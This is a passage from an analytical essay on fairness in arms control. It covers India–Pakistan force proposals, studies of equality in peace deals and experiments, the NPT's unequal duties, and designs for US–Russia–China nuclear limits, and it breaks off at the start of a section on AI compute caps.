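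The zones would also have constrained Pakistan, but zones of equal width could have let its forces return first. India kept its main attack forces deep inside the country, and in 2001–02 they took about three weeks to reach the border. Pakistan's forces had a much shorter distance to travel. India's later plans for quick attacks by smaller groups based closer to the border, often called Cold Start, were meant to remove this delay, and the zones would have made those plans very hard to carry out.

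In 2011, Pakistan proposed that both armies move heavy artillery 30 kilometres back from the Line of Control, but India did not accept. The withdrawal would have benefited both countries substantially by putting many border villages out of range of most guns. But the two armies' guns could have returned at different speeds on mountain roads. India would also have lost a means of firing at Pakistani posts that it accuses of helping militants to cross, while the militants would have faced no new limit.

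### India's reply that it must also plan for China

India replied that it could not plan its forces around Pakistan alone because it also faces China. Khan reports this argument but sees India's forces mainly as a threat to Pakistan. He cites a claim by India's army chief that India could deal with Pakistan in the first 96 hours of a war and then turn to China. Pakistan had reason to be alarmed by this claim, but the claim also shows that India was planning for two opponents.

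A calculation supports India's objection to proportional cuts. If India needs 500,000 of its 1.5 million troops for the Chinese border, it has one million left against Pakistan's 650,000, a ratio of about 1.5 to 1. If both countries cut 20 per cent and India still needs 500,000 troops for China, it has 700,000 left against Pakistan's 520,000, and the ratio falls to about 1.3 to 1. A 40 per cent cut would leave India with 400,000 against Pakistan's 390,000, which is almost parity.

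An equal percentage cut between two countries puts one at a disadvantage if it also has to match a third country that cuts nothing. India could not easily solve this problem through a separate deal with China, since the two countries never set the troop ceilings they promised in 1996. Pakistan can answer that it also needs troops to fight insurgencies and guard its border with Afghanistan. A fair formula would have to allow for both countries' other needs.

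The China argument is much weaker against low-force zones, because moving attack forces back from the Pakistani border would not reduce the number India could send to the Chinese border. India's better objection is that Pakistan's plan restricted armies but did not cover militant groups, which India regards as the main danger. Limits on Indian attack forces in exchange for verifiable Pakistani action against those groups would be unequal in form, but each country would gain protection from what it fears most.

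India and Pakistan had little reason to trust each other's offers. Khan admits that Pakistan knew its earlier proposals for regional nuclear restraint were unrealistic and used them to gain time for its nuclear programme. He also accuses India of answering Pakistani concessions with terms it knew Pakistan would refuse. Khan thinks failed talks hurt the weaker side more, because the stronger side learns the other's negotiating positions and can exploit them in the next crisis.

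American support might not have been enough for the restraint regime to succeed, although Khan calls the American failure to provide it historic. At least two of the three conditions Lippert identified for a stronger party to give up some of its lead were missing, because India could afford its conventional lead and its relations with Pakistan were poor. The plan also addressed a tank invasion and would not have stopped air and missile strikes like those India carried out in 2025.

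### Which duties can be identical

Identical duties work best for measures whose whole benefit comes from a single message. Notice of a missile test, for example, is as useful from a small country as from a large one. Inspections usually need to be scaled to the size of a country's forces because they sample those forces. Limits on forces also need scaling because they change what each army can do in a war.

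| Measure | Military purpose | Equity purpose | Suitable rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of missile tests | Makes a test less likely to look like an attack | Each country has to inform the other | Identical |
| Lists of nuclear sites | Slight, since the lists are incomplete | Strong, since both repeat the same promise | Identical |
| Hotlines | Help to arrange a ceasefire and explain accidents | Officials of equal rank speak directly | Identical |
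| Notice of exercises | Gives warning of a large attack | Limited, since small armies rarely have to report | Identical, with lower thresholds near borders |
| Inspections of military sites | Make hidden weapons riskier to keep | Even the strongest country admits inspectors | Scaled to the number of sites |
| Observation flights | Help countries without good satellites | Strong, since each may fly as often as it is overflown | Scaled roughly to territory |
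| Artillery withdrawal | Protects villages and reduces exchanges of fire | Both armies move back | Equal distances beyond gun range, adjusted for return times |
| Low-force zones | Give more time to respond to an invasion | Both accept limits on their own territory | Scaled to depth and return times |
| Cuts in troops | Change the likely outcome of a war | Depends on which measure the parties make equal | Scaled, with an allowance for third parties |

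However, a country with few weapons may rely on hiding them, so it can lose more by telling a stronger rival where they are than it gains from what it learns in return. India and Pakistan can exchange lists of reactors and other installations on equal terms because these are hard to hide anyway. But Pakistan would have good reason to refuse an equal exchange of lists of warhead storage sites, because India has more aircraft and conventional missiles with which to attack such sites.

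## Fairness, status and ratification: what equal terms achieve when they add little security

India and Pakistan exchange lists of nuclear sites every January, although neither learns much from the other's list. Governments often bargain hard for equal terms like these, even though the terms do little for their security. Some of their reasons have more to do with reaching an agreement than with fairness.

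### Why negotiators settle on equal numbers

Equal numbers give both sides a place to stop bargaining. Schelling called such an outcome a focal point, one that people choose because each expects the other to choose it. In one of Schelling's puzzles, people won a prize only if they divided $100 into two piles the same way as an unseen partner, and most made two piles of $50.

Suppose countries A and B would both accept any tank ratio between 1 to 1 and 1.5 to 1 rather than have no treaty. If A proposes 1.2 to 1, B can ask for 1.1, and A can reply by asking for 1.3. Neither has a good reason to stop at any of these figures. A ratio of 1 to 1 is easier to hold to, because any other figure puts one country ahead.

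Equality is only one of several simple rules. *Fairness Issues in Negotiation* (Albin, 1992) lists proportional shares and splitting the difference as other typical focal points. According to Albin's *Justice, Fairness and Negotiation*, American and Soviet negotiators usually endorsed either equal ceilings and freezes or equal percentage cuts. In the Vienna troop talks, NATO's equal ceiling and the Warsaw Pact's equal percentage cut were both obvious answers. Albin thinks shared ideas of fairness help mainly when the parties are about equal in power. A much stronger party may see no need to consider equal shares.

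A stronger country that accepts an equal limit also acknowledges the other country as its equal. Japan wanted this acknowledgement when it rejected its naval ratio, and Egypt got some of it from the limits on Israeli forces in zone D. The stronger country loses little by acknowledging equality unless the weaker one builds up to the limit.

A weaker country may refuse a deal it finds humiliating, even if the deal would make it safer. The negotiation scholar William Zartman argues that parties reject terms that violate their own idea of justice, and that weaker parties under great pressure often prefer continued conflict to an imposed settlement.

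Equal numbers are also easy to defend at home. A senator can see that two ceilings of 2,400 are the same without knowing anything about throw-weight, and the Jackson amendment made equality a political test for later nuclear treaties. But an equal ceiling will not seem fair to every voter, because voters have different ideas of fairness. In *What's Fair in International Politics?*, Powers, Kertzer and colleagues (2022) surveyed a national sample of Americans and found that some think of fairness as equality and others as equity, meaning that what people get should match what they put in. Those who stressed equity cared far more about whether allies shared the burden. In *Fair Play?*, Brutger and Rathbun (2020) used a survey to show that both ideas also affected Americans' support for trade deals.

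An equal ceiling avoids an argument over how many extra tanks a long border or a large population justifies. Negotiators still have to decide what to count, as the criticism of SALT II showed.

### When identical treatment is unfair

Tannenwald, in *Justice and Fairness in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, defines fairness as treating like cases alike, which leaves open what to do when cases differ. For instance, a country with two fronts is less safe than others under the same ceiling. Albin describes an alternative, equal sacrifice, under which each party gives up an amount in proportion to its resources and its ability to bear the loss.

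The Montreal Protocol of 1987, a successful treaty limiting chemicals that damage the ozone layer, used unequal duties of this kind. As Druckman and Albin describe in *Distributive justice and the durability of peace agreements*, it based each country's cuts on its 1986 level, exempted developing countries for the first ten years, and offered them money and technical help. In the long run, rich and poor countries were to share the costs equally. The time limit probably made the exemption easier for rich countries to accept.

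The argument for unequal treatment is open to abuse, since a government can choose whichever principle suits it. The United States preferred an equal percentage cut when it was ahead of Japan in 1934, but insisted on equal ceilings forty years later when it was behind the Soviet Union in missile launchers. Its circumstances had changed, so it may have had good military reasons for both positions. But a government's claim about fairness is more convincing if it also accepts the principle when it stands to lose.

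### Sixteen peace agreements

Druckman and Albin tested whether fair terms help agreements last. They studied 16 agreements meant to end civil wars, from Zimbabwe in 1980 to Sierra Leone in 1996. Two coders read each text and looked for four principles: equality, proportionality, compensation for past harm, and need. The coders scored each principle 0 if it was absent, 1 if marginal, and 2 if the agreement would have been fundamentally different without it.

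Druckman and Albin compared these scores with ratings of how well the parties carried out each agreement. They also used an existing index of how difficult each conflict was, which gave one point for each of eight obstacles, such as a hostile neighbouring state, more than 50,000 soldiers or a war over secession. Their data show a clear pattern:

| Equality score | Agreements | Failed | Partly succeeded | Succeeded | Average difficulty (0–8) |
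|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1.8 |
| 1.33–1.67 | 6 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 3.7 |
| 0–1 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 5.0 |

The correlation between equality and success was 0.76, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. For the other three principles it was between 0.10 and 0.16.

The most equal agreements also came from the easiest conflicts, as the last column of the table shows, which may explain some of their success. Difficulty had a correlation of −0.65 with success. When Druckman and Albin allowed for difficulty, the correlation between equality and success fell to 0.63, which is still substantial. They conclude that equal terms reduce the damage a difficult conflict does to an agreement, although their test of this fell just short of statistical significance.

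With so few cases, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.9. The main calculations also leave out Rwanda because its president had signed under pressure. Its agreement had fair terms on paper but was followed by a genocide. Leaving Rwanda out did not change the correlation for equality, but it strengthened the result for the four principles combined.

A smaller test gave mixed results. Students rated two pairs of agreements, each pair from conflicts of similar difficulty. They judged Bosnia's agreement, which relied more on principles of justice than Cambodia's, to be the more durable of the two. But they judged Guatemala's less durable than El Salvador's, even though it also relied more on those principles. Druckman and Albin argue that Guatemala's agreement dealt mainly with past wrongs and that El Salvador's was weaker than the students thought. That may explain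 the second result, but they offered the explanation after seeing it.

The direction of causation is also uncertain. Equal terms may help keep the peace, or fighters who are ready to stop may find it easier to agree on equal terms. *Justice and Fairness in Negotiation* (Druckman and Wagner, 2016) describes a follow-up study that also linked equality to stable agreements and a more durable peace, but the study again used 16 agreements, mostly from the 1990s, so it adds little independent evidence.

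The study is even weaker evidence against proportionate limits. Proportionality appeared in only 5 of the 16 agreements and never scored above 1.33, so there was little of it to measure. One of the five was the Dayton settlement for Bosnia, which led to the 5:2:2 arms ratio that has lasted 30 years. Equality in a civil-war settlement also often means a share of political power for people who must live in the same country, which is very different from an equal number of tanks for two states.

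### Twenty arms-control negotiations

*Bargaining over Weapons*, Albin and Druckman's study of ten bilateral and ten multilateral arms-control negotiations, found less support for equal outcomes and more for fair treatment during the talks. It distinguished distributive justice, which concerns who gets what, from procedural justice, which concerns how the parties treat one another. In their related work, procedural justice means fair representation, fair play, openness and freedom from coercion.

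Fair procedure was strongly linked to effective negotiations in the bilateral cases but not in the multilateral ones, where distributive justice was linked to more substantial agreements. A party could therefore gain from an equal say in the talks even if it ended up with a lower limit.

These results are fragile because five of the ten bilateral cases largely account for the link with fair procedure. With ten cases, a correlation usually has to exceed about 0.63 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect in the multilateral talks. Cause is again hard to establish, because two governments that already want an agreement are more likely to share information and avoid threats, and also more likely to succeed.

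According to Druckman and Wagner, Albin and Druckman's study of 20 environmental negotiations found almost the reverse. Fair procedure predicted effectiveness in multilateral talks but not in bilateral ones. Arms and environmental negotiations may really differ in this way, perhaps because large environmental conferences depend more on giving every country a voice, but the difference could also be due to chance.

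### Students with unequal money

Laboratory experiments can show cause more clearly, because the researcher decides who gets more. Gallier, Kesternich and Sturm (2017), in *Voting for Burden Sharing Rules in Public Goods Games*, put 363 students in groups of three whose members received 20, 30 and 40 tokens. Each token a student paid into a common fund returned 0.6 tokens to every member of the group, so it cost the student 0.4 tokens but gave the group a net gain of 0.8.

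Sixty of the groups voted on how to share the payments. The three rules on offer resemble an equal numerical cut, an equal percentage cut and an equal ceiling. If a group pays in 60 tokens, they work like this:

| Rule | Payments by the students with 20, 30 and 40 tokens | Final holdings | Similar arms limit | Groups choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal payments | 20, 20, 20 | 36, 46, 56 | Equal numerical cut | 5 |
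| Proportional payments | 13.3, 20, 26.7 | 42.7, 46, 49.3 | Equal percentage cut | 13 |
| Equal final holdings | 10, 20, 30 | 46, 46, 46 | Equal ceiling | 28 |

The other 14 groups failed to agree. Equal final holdings won most often, but the students largely voted in their own interest. Those with 20 tokens cast 71 per cent of their votes for equal holdings, while those with 40 cast 20 per cent for equal holdings and half for equal payments.

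Only 1 of 29 groups failed to agree when two votes out of three were enough, compared with 13 of 31 when all three had to agree. Under unanimity, the richest students' support for equal payments fell from 61 per cent in the first round to 24 per cent in the third, and most of them moved to proportional payments. Groups that failed to agree earned an average of 36.5 tokens each, compared with 44 in groups that chose their own payments without a vote.

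Having more can also change what people consider fair. Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Income Inequality and Self-Serving Belief in Burden-Sharing*, asked 550 people about a similar game. Some imagined having 40 tokens, some imagined having 20, and a control group had no assigned role. On a five-point scale, those who imagined having 40 rated equal payments 0.38 points fairer than the control group did, and rated a rule that takes a larger share from the rich 0.39 points less fair. Imagining 20 tokens made no clear difference.

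People may also feel more entitled to an advantage they have earned. *On the performance of rule-based contribution schemes under endowment heterogeneity* (Kesternich, Lange and Sturm, 2017) compared groups whose members earned unequal amounts through effort with groups that received them at random, and concluded that the source of the inequality affects what people see as a fair burden. Governments usually think they have earned their military lead, so they may resist giving it up more than students resist giving up a windfall.

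The popularity of equal final holdings probably does not carry over to arms control. The students could not attack one another, so a rich student who accepted equality lost some money but no safety. Two poorer students could also outvote a rich one, which cannot happen when every party must sign a treaty. The results on unanimity and self-interest are more relevant, because states also have vetoes and reasons to favour principles that suit them. But diplomats can talk for years and trade concessions across issues, whereas these students had three silent rounds of voting. Some groups may have failed to agree only because their members could not coordinate.

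### The unequal bargain of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty has lasted since 1970 with openly unequal duties. It allows nuclear weapons only to the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China, which had all tested one before 1967. The other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and must accept inspection of all their nuclear facilities. The five accept inspections voluntarily, and inspectors see only a tiny fraction of their facilities.

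In return, the treaty promised non-nuclear states access to peaceful nuclear technology and good-faith negotiations on disarmament. These states also gained security from one another's promises, since a country can more safely give up nuclear weapons if its neighbours do the same. But the disarmament promise had no deadline, and in 1995 the members extended the treaty indefinitely, which made the unequal duties permanent unless the five nuclear states disarm. The Montreal Protocol, by contrast, set a time limit on its exemption.

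Tannenwald's account helps separate three complaints about this arrangement. The first is about procedure, because international inspectors check that non-nuclear states keep their promises, but no similar body checks progress on disarmament. The second is about distribution. Some countries have nuclear weapons or a nuclear-armed ally while others have neither, and access to technology is also unequal. In 2013, for example, South Korea objected that the United States let Japan, but not South Korea, enrich uranium. The third is about recognition. Sovereign states are supposed to be equals, but many people still associate nuclear weapons with great-power status.

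Complaints about procedure, the distribution of weapons and unequal rights need different remedies. When the five nuclear-weapon states recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty let inspectors into a few civilian reactors, they make the procedure look fairer but keep all their weapons. Large nuclear cuts would do more to change the distribution of weapons, although the five would still have a right that other members lack.

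India's case shows how recognising one country can offend another. India refused to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it called discriminatory, and tested nuclear weapons. The United States still agreed to sell it civilian nuclear technology, and in 2008 other suppliers made an exception for India. Indian leaders thought this corrected an old injustice. Pakistan asked for the same treatment and did not get it, then blocked talks on a treaty to end the production of material for nuclear weapons.

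Sceptics reply that governments consider their security when deciding whether to build nuclear weapons, and complain about unfairness when it is useful to do so. In support of this view, nearly every country has long stayed in the treaty despite its unequal duties. Tannenwald answers that many countries with no interest in nuclear weapons make the same complaints.

The treaty's recent review conferences do not settle the argument. The 2026 conference was the third in a row to end without an agreed outcome, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) attributes the failure mainly to a dispute over Iran. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* recounts that Russia blocked agreement in 2022 over references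 to a Ukrainian nuclear plant that it occupied, and that the United States did so in 2015 over a proposed conference on a Middle Eastern zone free of weapons of mass destruction. Only the 2015 dispute clearly involved an old complaint about unequal treatment, the Arab states' objection that Israel has nuclear weapons and remains outside the treaty. The five nuclear-armed members also resisted significant new steps towards disarmament in 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome*.

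Tannenwald's better evidence is that non-nuclear states are reluctant to accept stricter inspections, tighter rules on leaving the treaty or limits on producing their own nuclear fuel. Brazil's delegate argued in 2013 that members should reject measures that would make the treaty more unequal. Cost and commercial interests also explain some of this resistance, as Tannenwald accepts. But the nuclear-armed states now need the others' consent to strengthen the treaty, and they have done too little on disarmament to get it easily.

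## A smaller third party: China and nuclear limits

The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five nuclear powers, whose arsenals differ greatly in size. China has about a sixth as many usable warheads as the United States and a seventh as many as Russia, but its arsenal is growing faster than theirs. Treaties have limited only the American and Russian arsenals, and the last of those limits ended in February 2026.

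### What the three countries have

The estimates below, for January 2026, come from Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*.

| | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed warheads | 1,770 | 1,796 | 34 |
| Stored warheads | 1,930 | 2,604 | 586 |
| Military stockpile | 3,700 | 4,400 | 620 |
| Retired warheads not yet dismantled | 1,342 | 1,020 | 0 |
| Long-range missile launchers on land | 400 | 324 | 475 |
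| Missile launchers on submarines | 280 | 208 | 72 |
| Long-range nuclear bombers | 65 | 60 | 0 |

Whether China is the smaller party, and by how much, depends heavily on what is counted. China keeps most of its warheads apart from its missiles, so the United States leads by about 50 to 1 in deployed warheads but 6 to 1 in total warheads. China already has more long-range launchers on land than either the United States or Russia.

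The Pentagon expects China to pass 1,000 warheads by 2030. In its latest report, it estimates that the stockpile grew from the low 200s in 2020 to the low 600s through 2024, with slower production in 2024 (El Cronista, *China could top 1,000 nuclear warheads by 2030*, 2026). Kristensen and Korda estimate that China added only about 20 warheads in 2025. It would have to add about 95 a year to reach 1,000 by the start of 2030. That looks unlikely at the recent pace, but production could speed up because China has enlarged a warhead plant in Sichuan (Liang, *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity*, 2026). Even 1,000 warheads would be only about a quarter of the U.S. or Russian stockpile (SIPRI, *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks*, 2026).

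### New START and its expiry

Equal limits suited the United States and Russia, whose arsenals were already close in size when they signed New START in 2010. The treaty limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads and set matching limits on missiles, bombers and launchers. It counted each bomber as one warhead, however many it could carry, and left out shorter-range weapons and warheads in storage. In September 2022, the last time both countries supplied figures, the United States declared 1,420 warheads and Russia 1,549, according to *Evaluating Current Arms-control Proposals* (Woolf, Sokov and Dai, 2024), a review for the International Institute for Strategic Studies.

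New START was failing long before it expired. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation, citing Western aims in Ukraine, but promised to keep to the treaty's limits.

In autumn 2025 Putin offered to observe the limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same and did not upset the balance, for example by building up its missile defences. President Donald Trump called the idea good but never accepted it, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. He wanted a new agreement that included China. On 6 February the Kremlin announced that American and Russian negotiators had agreed that talks needed to start quickly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). Officials from the two countries met in Geneva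 later that month, but in December Daryl Kimball wrote in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) that there were still no negotiations with either Russia or China.

Trump, Putin and President Xi Jinping of China held their countries' first three-way summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that their statement neither set limits nor laid out steps towards them.

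### What each government wants

The white paper *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (State Council Information Office, 2025) says that the countries with the largest arsenals have "special and primary responsibilities" and should continue to make "drastic and substantive reductions". It says the other nuclear powers should join negotiations "when conditions are ripe". In October 2026 a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman, Mao Ning, said it was unfair, unreasonable and impossible for China to join at this stage (Sputnik's *特朗普称正与中俄磋商无核化问题，中国外交部回应*, 2026). Xi did not repeat the condition in Shenzhen a month later, but one omission at a summit he was hosting is weak evidence of a new policy.

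The white paper does not specify how deep the cuts must be, so China can always answer that conditions are not yet ripe. The United States and the Soviet Union had more than 60,000 warheads between them in the mid-1980s, and cutting that total by more than 80 per cent has not brought China into negotiations. Trump told Fox News on the day of the summit that the Chinese ask whether the United States would give up 2,000 weapons, though he may not have been describing a formal offer. That cut would reduce the American stockpile to 1,700 and its lead over China from 6 to 1 to less than 3 to 1.

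Secretary of State Marco Rubio said a new agreement had to include China because of its "vast and rapidly growing stockpile," according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026). Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, told a conference in Geneva that "a bilateral treaty with only one nuclear power is simply inappropriate in 2026" (IBC World News' *U.S. Calls for New Nuclear Arms Control Treaty*, 2026). China's buildup is a good argument against a long treaty that would bind the United States while China kept building, but a poor one against Putin's one-year extension, because China could not have changed the balance much in a year.

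Russia wants what it calls a "new security equation", which would also cover missile defences and long-range conventional weapons. It has ruled out a new agreement on long-range nuclear weapons that ignores British and French arsenals, according to Fakti.bg's *Reuters: US discusses nuclear arms treaty with Russia in Geneva* (2026). Leonid Brezhnev asked for compensation for the same two arsenals in 1974. Adding Britain's roughly 225 warheads and France's 290 to the US total would bring the Western total to 4,215, still slightly below Russia's 4,400. However, the United States, Britain and France together have more deployed warheads than Russia, 2,170 compared with 1,796.

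Britain and France could make the same argument as China, since each has less than half as many warheads as China. But they are American allies, and in July 2025 they declared that they could coordinate their nuclear forces. Russia therefore has a better case for counting British and French weapons with America's than the United States has for counting China's with Russia's.

### One ceiling, a ratio or a freeze

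The United States has proposed that a new treaty with Russia count all warheads, including those in storage. Russia has about 1,800 short-range warheads and the United States only 200, so this measure would cover a large Russian advantage that New START ignored. Applied to all three stockpiles, the main designs would work like this:

| Design | American limit | Russian limit | Chinese limit | United States | Russia | China |
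|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ceiling at the American level | 3,700 | 3,700 | 3,700 | No change | Cuts 700 | May add 3,080 |
| One ceiling of 1,550 | 1,550 | 1,550 | 1,550 | Cuts 2,150 | Cuts 2,850 | May add 930 |
| One ceiling at the Chinese level | 620 | 620 | 620 | Cuts 3,080 | Cuts 3,780 | No change |
| Ratio of 5:5:1 | 3,100 | 3,100 | 620 | Cuts 600 | Cuts 1,300 | No change |
| Ratio of 5:5:2 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 1,000 | Cuts 1,200 | Cuts 1,900 | May add 380 |
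| Freeze | 3,700 | 4,400 | 620 | No change | No change | No change |

A single ceiling works badly when one party's arsenal is much smaller than the others'. A ceiling at the American level would let China expand its stockpile to six times its present size. A ceiling low enough to prevent any Chinese expansion would require the United States and Russia to scrap more than 80 per cent of their usable warheads.

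A ratio can restrain China without such deep cuts. At 5:5:2, China could have the 1,000 warheads the Pentagon expects it to have, while the United States cut its stockpile by about a third and Russia by more than 40 per cent. These cuts would partly meet China's demand for reductions. But China would have to sign a treaty that recorded its inferior share, as Japan did in 1922.

A freeze requires nobody to scrap anything, but it would restrict China the most because China has the most expansion under way. On the Pentagon's projection, China would forgo 380 warheads that it would otherwise add by 2030. China once favoured a freeze on construction near its border with India, where it was ahead.

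Kimball proposes that all five recognised nuclear powers freeze their forces, especially long-range missiles and bombers, and pledge not to add warheads to the missiles and bombers they already have. The pledge is essential because a freeze on missiles and bombers alone would stop China's expansion but leave the United States its quickest way to expand, which is to add stored warheads to existing missiles. Kristensen and Korda estimate that the United States has about 1,370 warheads on its missiles and enough in storage to raise that to nearly 2,700. Russia could add about 420.

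### Counting launchers instead

Equality is much easier to reach if the parties count launchers. If bombers are included, the United States has 745 long-range launchers, Russia 592 and China 547. Under a common ceiling of 550, the United States would give up 195 and Russia 42, and China could add three. China would gain formal parity, and the U.S. Senate would get the equal numbers the Jackson amendment called for. Silos and submarines are also far easier to count by satellite than stored warheads.

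The definition of a launcher would determine which countries had to cut. A limit covering only long-range missiles on land, set at the American level of 400, would require China to remove 75 launchers and allow Russia to add 76. China's DF-26 missile has a range of more than 3,000 kilometres and can carry a nuclear or a conventional warhead. Counting it would raise China's total from 547 to 847 launchers, the highest of the three countries.

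Equal numbers of launchers would also allow very unequal numbers of warheads. An American submarine-launched missile can carry up to eight warheads, while Kristensen and Korda estimate that most Chinese missiles carry one.

China might have a military reason to refuse even so. It has about 320 new silos for its DF-31 missiles, but Kristensen and Korda assign only about 150 warheads to them. An attacker who cannot tell which silos are armed has to aim at all of them, which takes 640 warheads at two per silo. If China had only 150 silos, 300 warheads would be enough. Empty silos may therefore protect the armed ones, and a launcher limit would make China choose between empty silos and other weapons.

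### Why China resists limits and openness

A ratio fixed today might leave China unable to respond if the United States improved its missile defences. Too few Chinese weapons might then get through, whatever the ratio, as in the earlier example of missile silos. The United States left the treaty limiting missile defences in 2002 and now plans a global system called Golden Dome, with interceptors in orbit. In May 2025 China and Russia jointly objected that the system would be free of constraints (ECNS's *China, Russia urge nuclear-weapon states to abandon Cold War mentality*, 2025). If a treaty capped China's warheads but not American interceptors, the United States could gradually weaken China's deterrent without breaking the treaty.

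Zhang (2026), in *China's Nuclear Buildup*, doubts that China is racing for parity and argues that the size of its force has depended on whom its leaders see as the main adversary. If Zhang is right, restraints on American defences might do more to slow China's buildup than an offer of equal numbers.

China also resists openness about its arsenal. In its white paper, it insists that transparency must be voluntary and that openness about "intentions and policies" matters most. China has a military reason to fear disclosure, because almost 95 per cent of its warheads are in storage and an enemy that knew where could try to destroy them before China loaded them onto missiles.

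That is a good reason to hide locations but a weaker one to hide the total, because knowing the total does not help anyone find a warhead. Disclosing the total could still hurt China if it were lower than its rivals had assumed. This danger was greater when China had about 200 warheads. It now has more than 600, along with mobile missiles and submarines that probably keep a near-continuous patrol.

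### Why the United States fears two rivals

Russia and China together have 5,020 stockpiled warheads, 1.4 times the American total. Under any equal ceiling, they could have twice as many as the United States. Robert O'Brien, a former national security adviser to Trump, has called for "numerical superiority to the combined Chinese and Russian nuclear stockpiles". On current estimates, the United States would need more than 1,300 extra warheads to achieve this, and building them would give both rivals a reason to build more. No treaty could also grant Russia or China the same right, since at most one of three parties can outnumber the other two combined.

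Russia's demand conflicts with this American fear. If the United States, Britain and France shared one limit of 1,550 deployed warheads, the roughly 400 that Britain and France deploy would leave about 1,150 for the United States. It would then face 1,550 Russian warheads, plus whatever China had.

How many nuclear weapons the United States needs depends on what they are for. Its submarines carry about 970 warheads that neither Russia nor China could count on destroying, and these alone could devastate both countries. If the purpose is to deter an attack on the United States, this is a strong argument against matching the two countries' combined total. The case for more weapons is stronger if American planners also want to be able to destroy enemy missiles before launch, because targeting China's new silos would take up to 640 more warheads. But such a build-up would confirm China's fear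 that its small force is vulnerable.

China and Russia have no treaty that obliges either to fight for the other. The more plausible danger is that one of them would exploit a war between the United States and the other. Large American conventional forces would probably help more against that danger than extra warheads would.

### Identical rules that suit the proposer

Woolf and colleagues reviewed one proposal from each country and found that one or both of the others rejected it. Each proposal would have required its sponsor to give up relatively little.

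China proposed that the five recognised nuclear powers promise not to use nuclear weapons first against one another. China has made that promise since 1964, so it would give up nothing new. The United States would have to withdraw a threat it uses to protect allies, and nobody could verify that the other powers meant their promise. Russia proposed a moratorium on land-based missiles with ranges above 500 kilometres after it had already deployed such a missile. The American idea of counting every warhead would have restricted Russia's short-range weapons most.

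In its white paper, China argues that nuclear forces and policies differ so much that no measures to reduce nuclear risks "can be universally applied". This is a reasonable objection to identical duties, but it is in tension with China's request that all five nuclear-weapon states make the same no-first-use pledge.

Woolf also suggested that the United States and Russia could pledge to stay within New START's limits after it expired, and Sokov thought Russia should not object in principle. The review treated Russia's refusal to talk during the war in Ukraine as a main obstacle. A year later Putin made nearly the same offer, but the United States let it lapse.

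### Exchanging unlike restraints

*Reimagining Nuclear Arms Control* (Acton, MacDonald and Vaddi, 2021) sets out nine measures that governments could adopt separately or in packages, as an alternative to searching for one fair number. Some would help every party, while others would address one country's worries and therefore need something in return.

Under one measure, China and the United States would stop producing plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons. China could still make them for civilian use but would put the new material under international inspection. The two countries would also exchange confidential figures on their existing stocks. The duties are identical, but the United States would give up almost nothing, because it stopped making these materials for weapons decades ago and has nearly 20,000 plutonium cores in storage. China would eventually run short of material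 for new warheads.

The cutoff would spare China a treaty that explicitly gives it a lower limit, but it would still fix China's inferiority in practice, so China would need a substantial concession in return. Acton and colleagues also propose a three-way ban on space-based missile defences, which would address China's worry about its deterrent more directly than American warhead cuts would. The United States and China could trade the ban for the cutoff.

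Golden Dome has made the exchange more valuable to China but harder for an American president to accept. The exchange would also not limit Russia's existing arsenal. Acton and colleagues therefore want a new American-Russian treaty alongside the other measures, but the Trump administration has rejected a treaty with Russia alone. Their longer-term proposal, a three-way limit on launchers and bombers, would meet the demand to include China but would face the disputes over which launchers to count.

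### Transparency without limits

Of the measures Acton and colleagues propose, China would probably find it easiest to accept a requirement that all three countries announce ballistic missile launches, missile defence tests and space launches. This would not reveal where China keeps its warheads or hold it to a lower limit than the other two. It would also help prevent Chinese officers from mistaking an American test for an attack, a mistake that becomes more dangerous as China becomes able to fire before incoming missiles land. The Pentagon reports that Chinese satellites can detect a long-range missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert commanders within three or four minutes.

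China has a notification agreement with Russia, and it gave some countries advance notice when it fired a long-range missile into the Pacific in September 2024. But it wants to decide for itself what notice to give. In August 2026 the United States and several other countries criticised a Chinese submarine missile test held in July. China's disarmament ambassador, Li Chijiang, replied that geopolitical calculations should not "hijack" China's goodwill in announcing launches, according to Global Times' *China rejects US-led statement on missile test notification* (2026).

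A notification agreement would not slow China's nuclear buildup, so it would not satisfy the American demand for limits. It is still a realistic first aim for the dialogue promised in Shenzhen, because all three countries already announce some launches and none would have to give up any weapons.

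## Caps on AI compute: what would count as equal or proportionate

China is further behind the United States in AI chips than in nuclear warheads, where the American lead is about 6 to 1. But the gap between their best AI models is much smaller than the gap in chips, so what an agreement caps matters as much as whether its limits are equal or proportionate.

### How far apart the two countries are

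Estimates of the chip gap between the United States and China depend on whether they count the chips in each country or the chips its companies own. The ratio is about 7 to 1 by location. *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of estimates from the research group Epoch AI, reports that 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips China makes itself. The ratio is at least 13 to 1 by ownership. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts the share of all Chinese companies at just over 5 per cent and falling.

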